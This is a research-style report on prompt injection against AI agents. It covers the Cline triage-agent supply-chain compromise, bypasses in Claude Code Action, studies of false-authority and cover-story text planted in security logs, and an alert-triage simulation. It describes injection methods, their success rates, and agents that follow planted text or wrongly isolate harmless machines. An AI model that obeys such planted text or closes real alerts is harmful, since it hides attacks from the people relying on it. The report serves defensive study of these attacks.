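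4. At about 2 a.m. UTC, another workflow built a nightly test release from the cached components. It would load the altered ones and run the attacker's code.
5. The nightly workflow held access tokens, which work like passwords for programs, for the three sites that distribute Cline. The attacker's code could copy them.

Two of those sites, the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, carry Cline's extension for code editors. The third, npm, carries Cline's command-line version. The nightly tokens could also publish ordinary releases, because the extension sites issue tokens for a publisher rather than a single product, and Cline used the same npm package for both kinds of release. Cline had recently celebrated five million installations, and a malicious extension would have reached everyone whose editor updated it automatically.

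Cline told Khan that requiring a maintainer to approve production releases had helped reduce the exposure. But this approval was a step in Cline's own workflow, so anyone with a token could bypass it and publish directly to the site.

Khan tested the start of this path on a copy of the repository, where the agent installed the package in every attempt. He did not attack Cline's own repository.

### Why limiting the agent's token did not contain it

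GitHub gives each workflow a token that determines what it may change in the repository. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the triage workflow's token could edit issues but only read the code. The workflow also had no access to the tokens for publishing releases (Willison, 2026). Someone who reviewed only these permissions might have concluded that an attacker could vandalise the list of bug reports and steal the key for Cline's paid access to the model, but do little else.

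The token's limits did not stop the triage workflow from writing to the cache. Any workflow running on the repository's main branch could add components to the cache that the nightly workflow used, even if none of its steps included caching. The nightly workflow then became a confused deputy, using its authority on behalf of whoever had supplied the components.

Permission to edit issues can also be more powerful than it looks. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes an attack on repositories that run two agents, a triage agent that anyone can start and a more powerful one that only trusted developers can start. An attacker who stole the triage agent's token could wait for a trusted developer to open an issue, then edit it before the powerful agent read it. That agent would accept the edited request because a trusted developer had opened the issue. Anyone checking an agent's permissions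 therefore also has to find out which other programs rely on anything the agent can change.

### The unanswered report and the unauthorised release

Khan reported the critical flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He followed up on 8 January, messaged the chief executive on 18 January and emailed again on 7 February. Cline had automated its replies to public bug reports, but in the 39 days after his private report Khan received only a ticket number.

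Khan published his findings on 9 February. Within 30 minutes, Cline removed the triage workflow and began replacing its credentials. The next day, an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to have working Cline tokens for npm and OpenVSX, and Khan told Cline. Cline replied on 11 February that it had revoked all its publishing tokens and found no unauthorised releases.

Cline's staff had deleted the wrong npm token. They had checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens, but that page did not list the exposed one. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool. Cline released a clean version at 11:23 and deprecated 2.3.0 at 11:30, according to OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), a copy of the official advisory. The unauthorised version had been available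 for about eight hours. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, puts downloads at roughly 4,000. The monitoring system of Likhith's company, StepSecurity, had flagged the unauthorised version 14 minutes after it appeared.

The intruder's only change to the previous version of the program was to add a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that runs on the user's own computer. Likhith calls OpenClaw a particularly dangerous payload because it can run commands and has a background service that survives restarts. But The Hacker News (2026) quotes Henrik Plate, a researcher at Endor Labs, who considered the impact low because the script did not install or start that service. Plate's view of the harm done is more convincing, because OpenClaw can do very little unless someone starts it.

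The advisory also rates the incident's severity as low. That is reasonable for OpenClaw but too low for the theft of the token, because the attacker could just as easily have published a program that copied developers' passwords. The number of people affected is unknown, because automated systems account for some downloads of any npm package. Microsoft's security researchers saw only a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. The editor extension was not affected because Cline had correctly revoked the tokens for the two extension sites.

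### Whether the intruder came in through the triage agent

Cline has confirmed that the triage workflow was vulnerable, that its staff left an exposed token active, and that a third party used that token. It is less certain how the third party obtained it.

Khan had already seen signs of an intrusion when he published his findings. Several nightly builds between 31 January and 3 February had failed in an unusual way that matched the traces left by a testing tool he had released. He concluded that someone had tampered with the cache. He wrote that the triage agent was the most obvious way in, but that it was unclear whether the intruder had used it.

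The strongest evidence for that route comes from *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026). Michael Bargury used an AI investigation tool to search GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, and recovered an issue that had disappeared from Cline's repository. An account whose name resembled that of GitHub's automation account had opened the issue on 28 January, 12 minutes after copying the repository. The title contained an injection modelled on Khan's. About five minutes later, the account closed the issue and changed the title to "user error". Khan confirmed that his test repository had been public, so a stranger could have found his method there before he disclosed it.

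This shows that somebody tried the attack on Cline's real repository three days before the unusual failures began. The public evidence does not establish whether the agent followed the instructions, because the script it was meant to run is gone and there is no public log of its actions. The evidence also does not directly connect the account with the person who used the token on 17 February. Bargury nevertheless calls the issue the confirmed point of entry in his first note, *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline’s Supply-Chain Compromise*. His longer report contains at least one error, as it dates Cline's advisory to about six hours before the release that the advisory describes. But anyone can check the issue itself against the archive.

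*AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw* quotes a later update in which Khan said more definitely that a different actor had found his test, used it to attack Cline, and obtained the credentials. In the post-mortem, Rizwan explains how an attacker could have got from an issue to the publishing tokens, but doesn't say that this intruder did so. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says that the intruder "reportedly" exploited the triage workflow.

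The intruder very probably got in through the triage agent. The attempted injection, the damaged nightly builds and the use of the token happened in the order expected from the attack path Khan described, and no other route is known. If so, Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) misleadingly says that someone exploited the flaw eight days after Khan disclosed it. Cline had closed the flaw by then, and the intruder was using a token stolen earlier. Cline could probably have prevented the theft by acting on Khan's private report during the first four weeks.

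The intruder's motive also has to be inferred. Bargury suspects the intruder was a bug hunter giving a demonstration, because OpenClaw was harmless and the same account had recently probed a New Relic repository that invited such tests. Even so, the intruder had no permission to install software on thousands of Cline users' machines.

### Revoking credentials after an intrusion

Removing the triage agent closed the attacker's probable way in, but it could not revoke a stolen token. Cline now checks that an old credential no longer works instead of relying on a management page. This check would have revealed the mistake in February if staff had tested the token the nightly workflow actually used.

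A similar failure affected Trivy, a security scanner, a few weeks later. Its maintainer, Aqua Security, reports that attackers extracted an access token from Trivy's GitHub Actions system in late February 2026. The team replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some, and on 19 March the attackers published a malicious version. Mondoo adds that the replacement took several days, during which the attackers could have used a still-valid credential to steal the new ones. Revoking every old credential before adding new ones to the system is therefore safer, even if it interrupts releases.

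A project can also stop keeping long-lived publishing tokens. With trusted publishing, npm accepts a release from a specified workflow, which authenticates with a short-lived credential. The release also carries an attestation, a signed record of where it was built. Likhith found that earlier Cline releases had used this method, but version 2.3.0 came from an ordinary user account and had no attestation. The difference helped StepSecurity notice the release, but npm still accepted it because the old token was valid. Plate therefore advises projects that adopt trusted publishing to also disable traditional tokens, and Cline has since done so.

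Users could check for attestations before installing a package. Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* describes this as practical only for packages that developers choose directly, because those packages can bring in hundreds or thousands of others. Trusted publishing also doesn't stop an attacker who controls the publishing workflow from releasing software under that workflow's identity, which requires no stolen token. Cline addressed this risk separately by removing the cache from every workflow that handles publishing credentials.

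### How common the pattern was

Cline added its agent less than three weeks after a public warning about this kind of set-up. In early December 2025, Daelman's *PromptPwnd*, an article for the security company Aikido, described workflows that put outsiders' text into a model's prompt while giving the model powerful tools and access to secrets. The article covered agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and a model service from GitHub. It called the Claude Code Action setting that Cline later used "extremely dangerous".

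Google had made the same mistake in its repository for Gemini CLI, its coding agent. Aikido tested a private copy of the triage workflow and got the agent to publish test credentials in the text of an issue. Google fixed the workflow within four days of Aikido's report. Aikido, which sells a scanner for such flaws, also said that at least five Fortune 500 companies were affected, but it did not name them.

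Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) provide a better estimate in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*. They wrote a program that traces outsiders' text through a workflow and ran it on 13,392 workflows that use AI. It flagged 519. They reviewed these by hand and judged 496 exploitable, or 3.7% of all the workflows tested. Nobody had previously reported 343 of the 496. The attacker's text could enter through an issue's title or body in 86.5% of the exploitable cases.

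Most of these cases were probably less serious than Cline's. The researchers judged them by reading the workflows, without attacking the live repositories. In some cases, the attacker could do little more than change labels or post comments, but 307 of the 496 involved running commands or other tools.

In 419 cases, a later script used the model's answer in an unsafe way. Such a script has to check the answer before using it, for example by accepting only labels from a fixed list. Taking tools away from the model would not fix these workflows, because the unsafe step is in the script.

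Wang and colleagues also found that projects mostly depend on their suppliers for protection. They examined 881 workflows in which outsiders' text could reach a model or a later script. A restriction in the supplier's software blocked the attack in 335 of them, while the workflow's author had added an effective restriction in only 56, and some had both. Yet only 21 of the 1,033 reusable components in their sample had a setting to control who could start them.

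### What suppliers changed

Anthropic's software had such a setting, but RyotaK found a way around it. Claude Code Action treated every GitHub app as trusted, although anyone can create an app and use it to open an issue in a public repository. Anthropic also used Claude Code Action to handle issues in the software's own repository, so an attacker could have altered the software and, through it, every project that depended on it. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub referred to Claude Code Action by September 2026.

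RyotaK reported the bypass on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later. The next day, RyotaK reported that Anthropic's example triage workflow let anyone start the agent. Anthropic's documentation described this option as risky, but projects that copied the example inherited it.

Fixing the related weaknesses took until April because RyotaK kept finding ways around the fixes. Anthropic stopped showing the agent's summary of its work publicly by default, removed secrets from the environment of programs the agent starts, and made the agent ignore issues edited after its workflow had begun. Anthropic rated the vulnerabilities 7.8 out of 10 and paid RyotaK $4,800. RyotaK, who has reported about 50 ways to get past Claude Code's permission system, still advises against letting outsiders start the agent.

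Microsoft (2026) then found another gap. Anthropic had kept secrets from commands the agent ran, but the agent's file-reading tool could still open a system file containing them. Anthropic blocked this on 5 May, six days after Microsoft reported it. Microsoft had started investigating after seeing attempted injections in public repositories that used agents from several suppliers, so the threat extended beyond researchers' tests.

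GitHub has introduced a more restrictive design, GitHub Agentic Workflows, which Microsoft recommends as a model for isolating agents from untrusted text. A developer declares the agent's task, permissions and allowed outputs in one file. This makes excessive permissions easier to notice, but the developer still has to limit them. *GH-AWTrace* (2026) identified 25,014 of these workflows in 5,051 repositories.

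Models have improved too. Isbarov and colleagues ran attacks on real workflows in temporary repositories, and Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted every injection placed in issues and proposed code changes. Both also resisted instructions in a planted configuration file, which holds project guidance that the agent's software treats as coming from the repository's owner. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted the injections in issues but followed the instructions in planted files.

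Such results don't make it safe to give a triage agent tools it doesn't need. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also resisted every injection that the researchers put in issues and code changes, but the closely related Opus 4.5 had followed the instructions in Khan's title each time. The researchers ran each attack five times. Five failures are statistically compatible with a success rate as high as 43%, and an attacker can open many more than five issues.

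Isbarov and colleagues also tested removing the agent's ability to run commands. This blocked the credential thefts that relied on commands, but five of nine attacks still worked, four of them by corrupting the agent's judgement of a code change. The restriction also prevented one of five legitimate code-review tasks, because that task needed to run commands. A bug-sorting agent would lose less from this restriction, and if an attacker still got it to apply the wrong label, a maintainer could change it.

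## Misleading text in security logs

An outsider had to open a bug report to reach Cline's triage agent. Someone attacking a website needs no extra step to reach a security model, because the model later judges the attack partly from the logged requests.

An intruder can send a website a request that contains a database command and, in place of the browser name, a note saying that this is an authorised test. The server logs both in one entry, which a model reads to decide whether an attack took place. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, point out that planting the note takes no extra effort, since the attack itself delivers it.

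A security team can't discard suspicious log entries the way a company can reject a suspicious email before a model reads it, because those are the entries it needs. Blocking an attacker's request doesn't keep its text out of the logs. The trade publication SC Media describes an attack called GhostJacking, which researchers from Tenet presented at DEF CON 34. In one version, Cloudflare's firewall blocked a web request but logged it, including a browser name disguised as output from a security scanner. That text could then mislead an AI agent when a user asked it to review and fix errors.

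### Four kinds of planted text

Pandey and Bhujang studied an attacker who can send traffic to a company's public services but has no account there and has never seen the model's prompt. For each task, they generated 200 log entries, 120 malicious and 80 harmless. The malicious ones recorded attacks such as database injection, attempts to log in with stolen passwords, and suspicious scanning. To each malicious entry they added misleading text in a field that an outsider could control. They used four kinds:

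- a plain command to ignore earlier instructions and call the entry harmless
- a false claim of authority, such as a note supposedly written by a SOC administrator
- imitated formatting, which makes the log appear to end and a finished verdict to follow
- a command made to look like encoded data

They gave the entries to GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, and asked it to classify them, summarise them or recommend a response. They ran each test with four set-ups. The first had no defence. The second put each field in labelled tags and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The third added a filter that replaced suspicious words. The fourth kept the tags without the filter and restricted the model to a fixed set of answers. With four kinds of text and three tasks, this made 48 conditions.

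An attack counted as successful if the model labelled a malicious entry benign, hid or played down the attack in its summary, or recommended doing nothing. The imitations of encoded commands failed in every condition, so the table omits them.

| Task | Planted text | No defence | Tags | Tags and filter | Tags and fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Plain command | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
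| Classify | False authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classify | Imitated formatting | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summarise | Plain command | 7% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Summarise | False authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summarise | Imitated formatting | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommend | Plain command | 9% | 4% | 8% | 1% |
| Recommend | False authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommend | Imitated formatting | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

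Plain commands never changed a classification, probably because developers train models to resist this well-known trick. False claims of authority made the same undefended classifier miss 68% of the malicious entries, so a company that tested it only with plain commands would have found no problem.

The malicious entries contained planted text in all 48 conditions, so the experiment doesn't directly separate the effect of the text from the model's ordinary mistakes. The entries with imitation encoded commands are a rough substitute for entries without planted text. GPT-4o-mini made no recorded errors on them, which suggests that it would have made few on malicious entries without planted text, unless the odd text made it more likely to flag them.

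### How a summary can mislead without a wrong label

Pandey and Bhujang found that imitated formatting distorted 96% of undefended summaries, although they recorded no explicit benign label in any of them. A summary can mislead by omission even when its statements are true. For example, a model could report that a visitor requested 40 pages in two minutes and that the server responded normally, but omit that one request contained a database command. Software that checked the summary for the word "benign" would not detect the omission.

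The count of explicit labels is probably too low. Pandey and Bhujang report no explicit benign labels for imitated formatting under any defence, but the example summary they print calls the entry benign. Some of the distorted summaries may therefore have been easier to detect than the figures suggest.

The model's explanation may not reveal the problem. For *The Weight of Evidence*, a DEF CON 34 poster, Sophena Wilson of Microsoft built a triage agent and altered one piece of evidence in each trial. Wilson reports that a single attacker-controlled field could change the verdict while the agent's reasoning stayed coherent. A reviewer therefore needs to see the original log entry as well. Pandey and Bhujang suggest making the model cite the fields that support any verdict that activity is harmless. An analyst could then notice if the verdict depended on a browser name.

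### How much the defences helped

Averaged over all tasks and all four kinds of text, the success rate was 26.6% with no defence, 17.3% with tags, 13.2% with tags and the filter, and 11.8% with tags and fixed answers. These averages include the imitation encoded commands, which never worked, and the plain commands, which rarely did. An attacker would use more effective text, and with the most successful kind for each task, the average was 68% with no defence, 26% with the filter and 30% with fixed answers. The last two figures are too close to rank with samples of this size, so tags and fixed answers, despite having the lowest overall average, were not clearly the best protection against a well-chosen attack.

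Restricting the model to fixed answers made one result worse. False claims of authority hid 15% of malicious entries from the classifier when the researchers used only tags, and 33% when they also fixed the possible answers. They suggest that having to choose between two answers made the model more likely to defer to the false administrator. This explanation is doubtful because their description of the set-up includes a third label, "suspicious". A fixed list prevents a model from writing arbitrary text, but the model can still choose the wrong answer.

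### Whether larger tests and newer models agree

Pandey and Bhujang tested GPT-4o-mini, which was already old at the time, and results for a single model go out of date quickly. They also wrote a simulated analyst based on earlier research. It predicted that plain commands would hide 92% of malicious entries from an undefended classifier, but the real figure was zero.

In *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested three production models on 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of them adversarial. The attacks aimed to hide activity, raise false alarms, extract information or take over the model's output. Without defences, they succeeded 83.4% of the time on average and up to 88.2%. It is fairer to compare this with the other study's 68%, for an attacker who picks the best text for each task, than with its 26.6%. Both studies found undefended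 models easy to mislead.

The two studies differ more on defences. Karanjai and colleagues combined an input filter, a stricter prompt and a check on the output, and report that this stopped 90.4% of the attacks that had worked, leaving a success rate of 8.4%. These figures imply a starting rate of about 87.5%, close to the highest they measured, so the reduction may not apply to all three models. In the smaller study, Pandey and Bhujang's best set-up cut the average success rate by only 56%. One likely reason is that they never used their filter and their fixed answers together.

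Karanjai and colleagues also split the planted text across several log entries, which worked 76.4% of the time. Each fragment looks harmless to a filter that checks one entry at a time, but the model reads the entries together. Pandey and Bhujang put each text in a single field, so their filter would probably have done worse against this method.

Newer models are much better at resisting misleading log text, at least when the attack requires them to run a planted command. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) had eight models diagnose faults from cloud logs and gave them tools to run commands that would fix the faults. The test software intercepted the commands before they took effect. In 160 trials per model, Llama 3.3 70B ran the planted command 86.2% of the time, GPT-4o 52.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 8.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never. The three oldest models ran it most often.

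Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran a dangerous command other than the planted one in 19.4% of the trials with planted text, but in none of 50 trials with harmless logs. This gap suggests that the text influenced the model even when it resisted the planted command, although the two sets of logs also differed in other ways.

Wording also affected whether the attack worked. GPT-4o resisted an obvious command in all five attempts, but followed one that cited a made-up company procedure every time. Microsoft's filter detected one of the 32 planted texts and Google's detected none. Both detected the same texts once Shah removed the surrounding log formatting, so a company that tests its filter on isolated examples may greatly overestimate how well it works on logs. Instructing the models to report findings without fixing anything worked better. Every model then ran the planted command less than 2% of the time,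 except Llama 3.3 70B, which still ran it 30% of the time.

### Whether the text reaches the model

Tests with generated logs also don't show whether planted text would reach the model in a real company. Software may shorten, rewrite or drop a field before any model reads it, and a log search may not select the planted entry. *The blind sentinel*, by the Emerging Evaluations Project, found that no attack succeeded when the search missed the planted entry, as happened with one planted entry among 100. An attacker can make the search more likely to select the text by sending it in many requests.

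*Poisoning the SOC*, a DEF CON 34 poster by John Seymour of Salesforce, examines which attacker-written fields survive storage in a production log platform, which of those then reach an agent, and which agents they can steer. The abstract lists suppressed alerts, decoy investigations, failed analyses and attacker-directed tool calls as practical consequences. It gives no success rates, so it supports the claim that planted text can get through a real system but can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

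At least one commercial product has had this problem. *Read Between The Logs*, Conference Intel's digest of a conference talk, says that text in a browser name could reach Google's Gemini Cloud Assist through the logs, and that Google fixed the flaw.

### Blocking or isolating the wrong machine

Planted text can also cause the opposite error, in which an automated system blocks or isolates something harmless. Xuan Dong Nguyen tested this on a deployed security system whose model could change firewall rules without approval. The attacker had no access to the system and could only cause activity on a computer it monitored. Planted text produced a harmful action in three of eight scenarios, and in one of those three the system blocked the company's own network gateway.

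Nguyen's defence limits where the details of an action can come from. If the model proposes blocking an address, ordinary code checks that the address came from a field that trusted software extracted from the log, and rejects it if the model took it from free text. None of the eight attacks got through the full defence, down from three, though with one model and so few scenarios the drop could be chance. But like the address check missing from Meta's reset tool, this check doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

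The check would not catch a false address in a trusted field. Attackers can forge the source address of some kinds of network traffic, and the software would then correctly extract the address of an innocent machine. A list of machines that the system may never block, starting with the gateway, would limit the damage.

Automated responders also make this error when they aren't following planted text. Barnes (2026), in *OpenSec*, put four models in charge of responding to a simulated break-in, with tools for isolating computers, blocking domains and resetting accounts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly took at least one of these actions in 45% of its 40 runs, and GPT-5.2 did so in 82.5%. The models identified the real threat whenever they acted, but they often also acted against harmless targets. The prompt listed all the response tools with examples, which may have encouraged the models to use them.

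Every scenario contained planted text. Text tailored to the situation steered an action in 15% to 25% of runs, depending on the model, while obvious commands did so in at most 7%. Barnes treats taking excessive action and being steered by planted text as separate problems. Sonnet 4.5 was the most restrained of the four models but still followed tailored text in 20% of runs.

If a model is this quick to act, an attacker might not need to plant any text. Making a harmless computer look suspicious could be enough to get it isolated. The models had checked trusted evidence about the target before only 37.5% to 54.2% of their containment actions. Software could enforce that check before it isolates anything.

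A wrong response can also create a new weakness. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, attacked agents that diagnose and repair faults in IT systems. They planted a cover story instead of an instruction. In their main example, the attack has three steps:

1. The attacker sends faulty requests, so that the error log contains text suggesting an older version of the database software as the remedy.
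2. The attacker causes enough further errors to raise an alert, which starts the agent.
3. The agent reads the log and recommends the older version, which has a known flaw that the attacker can then exploit.

The attack worked on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and got past filters from Microsoft and Meta. Pasquini and colleagues stopped it by sanitising the user-supplied text in logs before the agents read them, without reducing the agents' performance. Sanitising suits fault repair because the diagnosis rarely depends on a visitor's exact words. It would be harder in a SOC, where those words may be the only evidence of an attack.

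A blocked gateway is at least easier to notice than a wrongly closed alert, and Wilson recommends that teams monitor silent closures first.

### Text that criminals write for AI filters

Criminals have started writing text to mislead AI security tools. The documented cases involve emails and malware files, and none used a web request or failed login to plant text in a victim's logs. One early example is an email of 6 September 2025 that posed as a Booking.com invoice. According to SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners*, the email contained hidden instructions for an LLM to classify it as benign. Its attachment exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in 2022. The security company StrongestLayer found the email, but there is no evidence that the hidden text caused a filter to misclassify it.

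Most attempts are less direct. Bertiger and Wescott, of the email security company Sublime Security, report that injections like those in the headlines made up less than 1% of what they saw. They describe a fake cloud storage notice that hid text from a genuine Adidas newsletter, and a fake healthcare message that hid part of a romance novel. The senders apparently hoped that a filter would average the harmless text with the rest. Bertiger and Wescott call this indirect prompt injection, although the hidden text gave no instructions.

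Sublime's filter caught both messages. Wescott told IT Brew that he had seen a few dozen different cases in one week but "did not see it work". His evidence is biased toward failed attacks, because a security company knows most about the messages its own product stops. An email that got past the filter would enter the company's records only if somebody reported it later.

In June 2026, Sublime published *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026), which describes a case that looked more like a laboratory attack. A phishing message was followed by a passage that resembled browser data and an AI assistant's description of its own task. Scholten and Filar interpret the passage as an attempt to make a scanner treat it as its own reasoning. But it opens with what looks like a request about old HTML editors, so the criminal may have used an AI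 assistant to write the email and accidentally pasted in some of its background text. Sublime's filter flagged the emails in either case.

Counting suspicious messages can exaggerate the threat. Microsoft (2026) searched email for invisible characters that attackers can use to hide instructions to a model. Matches rose from about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 to more than 1.3 million the next day. Researchers examined a sample and found no instructions to an AI. Spammers had inserted the characters into words such as "funding" so that filters would not recognise the words. Microsoft says that over 99% of the messages triggered protections that did not depend on detecting the characters.

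Criminals seem increasingly interested in indirect prompt injection. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reports that sellers on closed forums advertise tools for it. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) cites a study of 16 forums by the security company Bitsight, in which mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and a common protocol for connecting agents to tools rose by 67% between February and August 2026. Because the figure combines all three topics, it's unclear how much of the increase concerned injection. Forum talk is also weak evidence of successful attacks.

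Malware authors have tried similar methods on the models that analyse suspicious files. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a prototype containing a plain command to ignore previous instructions. The command failed against the models tested. A year later, SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* described malware for Apple computers containing 38 fake system messages, and linked it with high confidence to a group of attacks aligned with North Korea. The messages were meant to make a model abandon or refuse its analysis, so the attack could succeed without a false verdict.

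Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) describes spyware similarly designed to make a model refuse to analyse it. Conventional methods, such as searching a file for known patterns or watching what it does, still detect the spyware. The trick is most dangerous where a model examines each file first and the software treats a missing answer as a clean result. A safer system would send any file the model refuses to analyse to conventional tools or a person.

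## Alert triage tested as part of a full detection system

In most tests of misleading log text, researchers choose in advance which entries the model sees. In a company, other software first selects the events that trigger alerts. One attack may trigger several alerts, so wrongly closing one doesn't always hide the attack. For *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (November 2026), Jérémy Canale built a full detection system and counted how many attacks disappeared from the analysts' queue.

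### A simulated company with known attacks

Canale simulated a company modelled on Google's public descriptions of its infrastructure. The simulated company has 200 employees with 343 devices, and 23 services running on 166 machines. Its 35 log sources produce about 415,000 events a day.

The simulator plants attacks of 26 types. In one, an employee uses emergency access when there is no emergency, and in another, a service reads far more data than usual. The simulator also adds harmless activity that looks similar, such as real emergencies and nightly backups. Because it labels every planted event, Canale could see which attacks each stage found or lost. This is rarely possible with real logs, because nobody can count the undetected attacks.

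The system has three stages:

1. Detectors turn suspicious events into signals.
2. Fusion software combines signals about the same person, device or service into a risk score between 0 and 1, and raises an alert when the score reaches 0.7.
3. An LLM reads each alert and decides whether an analyst should see it.

If the current risk is *r* and a new signal has weight *w*, the new risk is 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*). A signal's weight is its score divided by 1 + *f*/10, where *f* is the number of times its rule fires each day, so signals from rules that fire often count for less. For example, a signal with a score of 0.8 from a rule that fires ten times a day has a weight of 0.4. One such signal gives a risk of 0.4, a second from another rule raises it to 0.64, and a third raises it to 0.78, which is enough for an alert. The risk halves every six hours.

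On an average day in the LLM tests, about 422,500 events produced 4,732 signals and 85 alerts. For each alert, the model received up to 25 of the underlying events and some background, such as an employee's role and usual working hours. The prompt included an instruction to treat every field as untrusted data. The model labeled each alert "malicious", "benign" or "needs review" and gave its confidence in the label. The software closed alerts labeled "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.7.

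### What an unrestricted model closed

Canale tested two Google models, the small Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and the stronger Gemini 4. The simulation contained 73 attacks in the scored period, and fusion detected 39 of them. An attack counted as lost if the model closed every alert about it.

| Set-up | False positives a day | Detected attacks lost |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 32.7 | 0 of 39 |
| Flash-lite | 2.7 | 17 of 39 |
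| Flash-lite with the confidence rule | 7.3 | 11 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 with search tools | 9.3 | 9 of 39 |
| Gemini 4, with severe signals sent straight to analysts | 2.0 | 9 of 39 |

When the models could close alerts without restriction, they removed about 90% of the false positives but also 31% to 44% of the detected attacks. The confidence rule let a model close an alert only if it stated a confidence of at least 0.9 and the risk score was below 0.9. With flash-lite, this rule recovered about a third of the lost attacks.

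At ten minutes per alert, removing 30 false positives a day saves an analyst about five hours. The proportion of attacks missed as a result is more meaningful than the number, because the simulated company faces about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real company with 200 employees would.

Both models made these mistakes by misjudging real events. Neither cited an event that was missing from the alert, so software that only checked citations would not have caught the mistakes.

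Canale also simulated letting the model isolate anything it confidently called malicious. This contained 17 attacks with a median delay of 8.9 minutes, compared with 32 attacks and 28.7 minutes when a person reviewed every alert. Automation cut human reviews from 76 a day to 6, but two of its 16 daily actions affected harmless activity.

### Fixed instructions and cover stories

Canale first planted fixed instructions, such as commands to classify the activity as benign, and ran each simulated attack with and without them. The instructions almost never worked. Even with instructions in every field the attacker could write, flash-lite closed only one attack because of the text, and kept open three that it would otherwise have closed. Gemini 4 closed none. About 10% of verdicts changed for unrelated reasons, so flash-lite's one failure could easily be due to chance. Pandey and Bhujang likewise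 found that plain commands failed where false context succeeded.

The next test used an adaptive attacker. Flash-lite played this role, adjusting each attempt after seeing only the verdict on the previous one. It wrote text for fields that an intruder legitimately controls, such as the name of the intruder's own program or the reason given for emergency access. It had eight attempts per attack against flash-lite and four against Gemini 4. The Gemini 4 test ended after 28 attacks because the research budget ran out.

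| Result | Flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks closed without any planted text | 19 of 46 | 4 of 28 |
| Share of the others closed after one attempt | 22% | 17% |
| After four attempts | 37% | 17% |
| After eight attempts | 56% | not tested |
| After four attempts, with the confidence rule | 22% | 8% |
| After eight attempts, with the confidence rule | 30% | not tested |

The planted texts that worked were cover stories, such as claims of authorised maintenance or a routine check. In total, flash-lite closed 34 of 46 attacks, including those it closed without any planted text. Gemini 4 was much harder to mislead, but its percentages are based on only 24 attacks (17% is four attacks and 8% is two).

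These rates could be too high for a real intrusion, because an intruder rarely sees the verdict on an alert. Flash-lite also called the activity malicious in 85% of attempts against it, and Gemini 4 in 81%, so an analyst might have noticed the intruder before a story worked. But the attacker was itself a small model, and a more capable one might write better stories.

An intruder could rehearse on a copy of the company's model. Rehearsing on a different model helps less. Canale replayed the attacker's texts against two models trained specifically for triage. The texts raised one model's closure rate from 28% to between 36% and 40%, and hardly changed the other's average. But an intruder who could pick the best text for each attack would have got the second model to close 11 of 34 attacks instead of 5.

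A company can check some cover stories against its own records. If an employee cites a maintenance ticket, for example, ordinary code can check whether the ticket exists and covers that machine at that time.

### When closing an alert pays

Canale trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to triage alerts with reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a model according to scores for its answers. Besides points for citing the right events, the model received these scores:

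| Decision | False alarm | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Close the alert | +1 | −1 |
| Send it to review | 0 | +0.5 |
| Call it malicious | −0.5 | +1 |

If an alert has probability *p* of being an attack, closing it earns (1 − *p*) − *p*, or 1 − 2*p*, points on average, and sending it to review earns 0.5*p*. Closing therefore earns more whenever *p* is below 0.4. If 100 alerts each have a 30% chance of being an attack, closing them all earns about 40 points and reviewing them all earns about 15, but closing them misses about 30 attacks.

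Under these scores, a model that maximised its average score would send an alert to review only if the chance of an attack, *p*, was between 40% and 50%. Above 50%, calling the alert malicious earned more on average (1.5*p* − 0.5) than review did.

Actual costs would give a very different threshold. Suppose a review costs $25 and a missed attack costs $50,000. Closing an alert then has a lower expected cost than reviewing it only if the probability that it is an attack is below 25/50,000, or 0.05%. This is 1/800 of the threshold in Canale's reward. In the earlier example of a queue with 10 attacks among 10,000 alerts, the average alert has a 0.1% chance of being an attack, so even an average alert would be worth reviewing.

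In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) give almost the same rule. Their threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a missed attack, which also comes to 0.05% in this case. They tested it on network traffic with two conventional classifiers, not LLMs, and assumed that a missed attack costs only ten times as much as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 9.1%.

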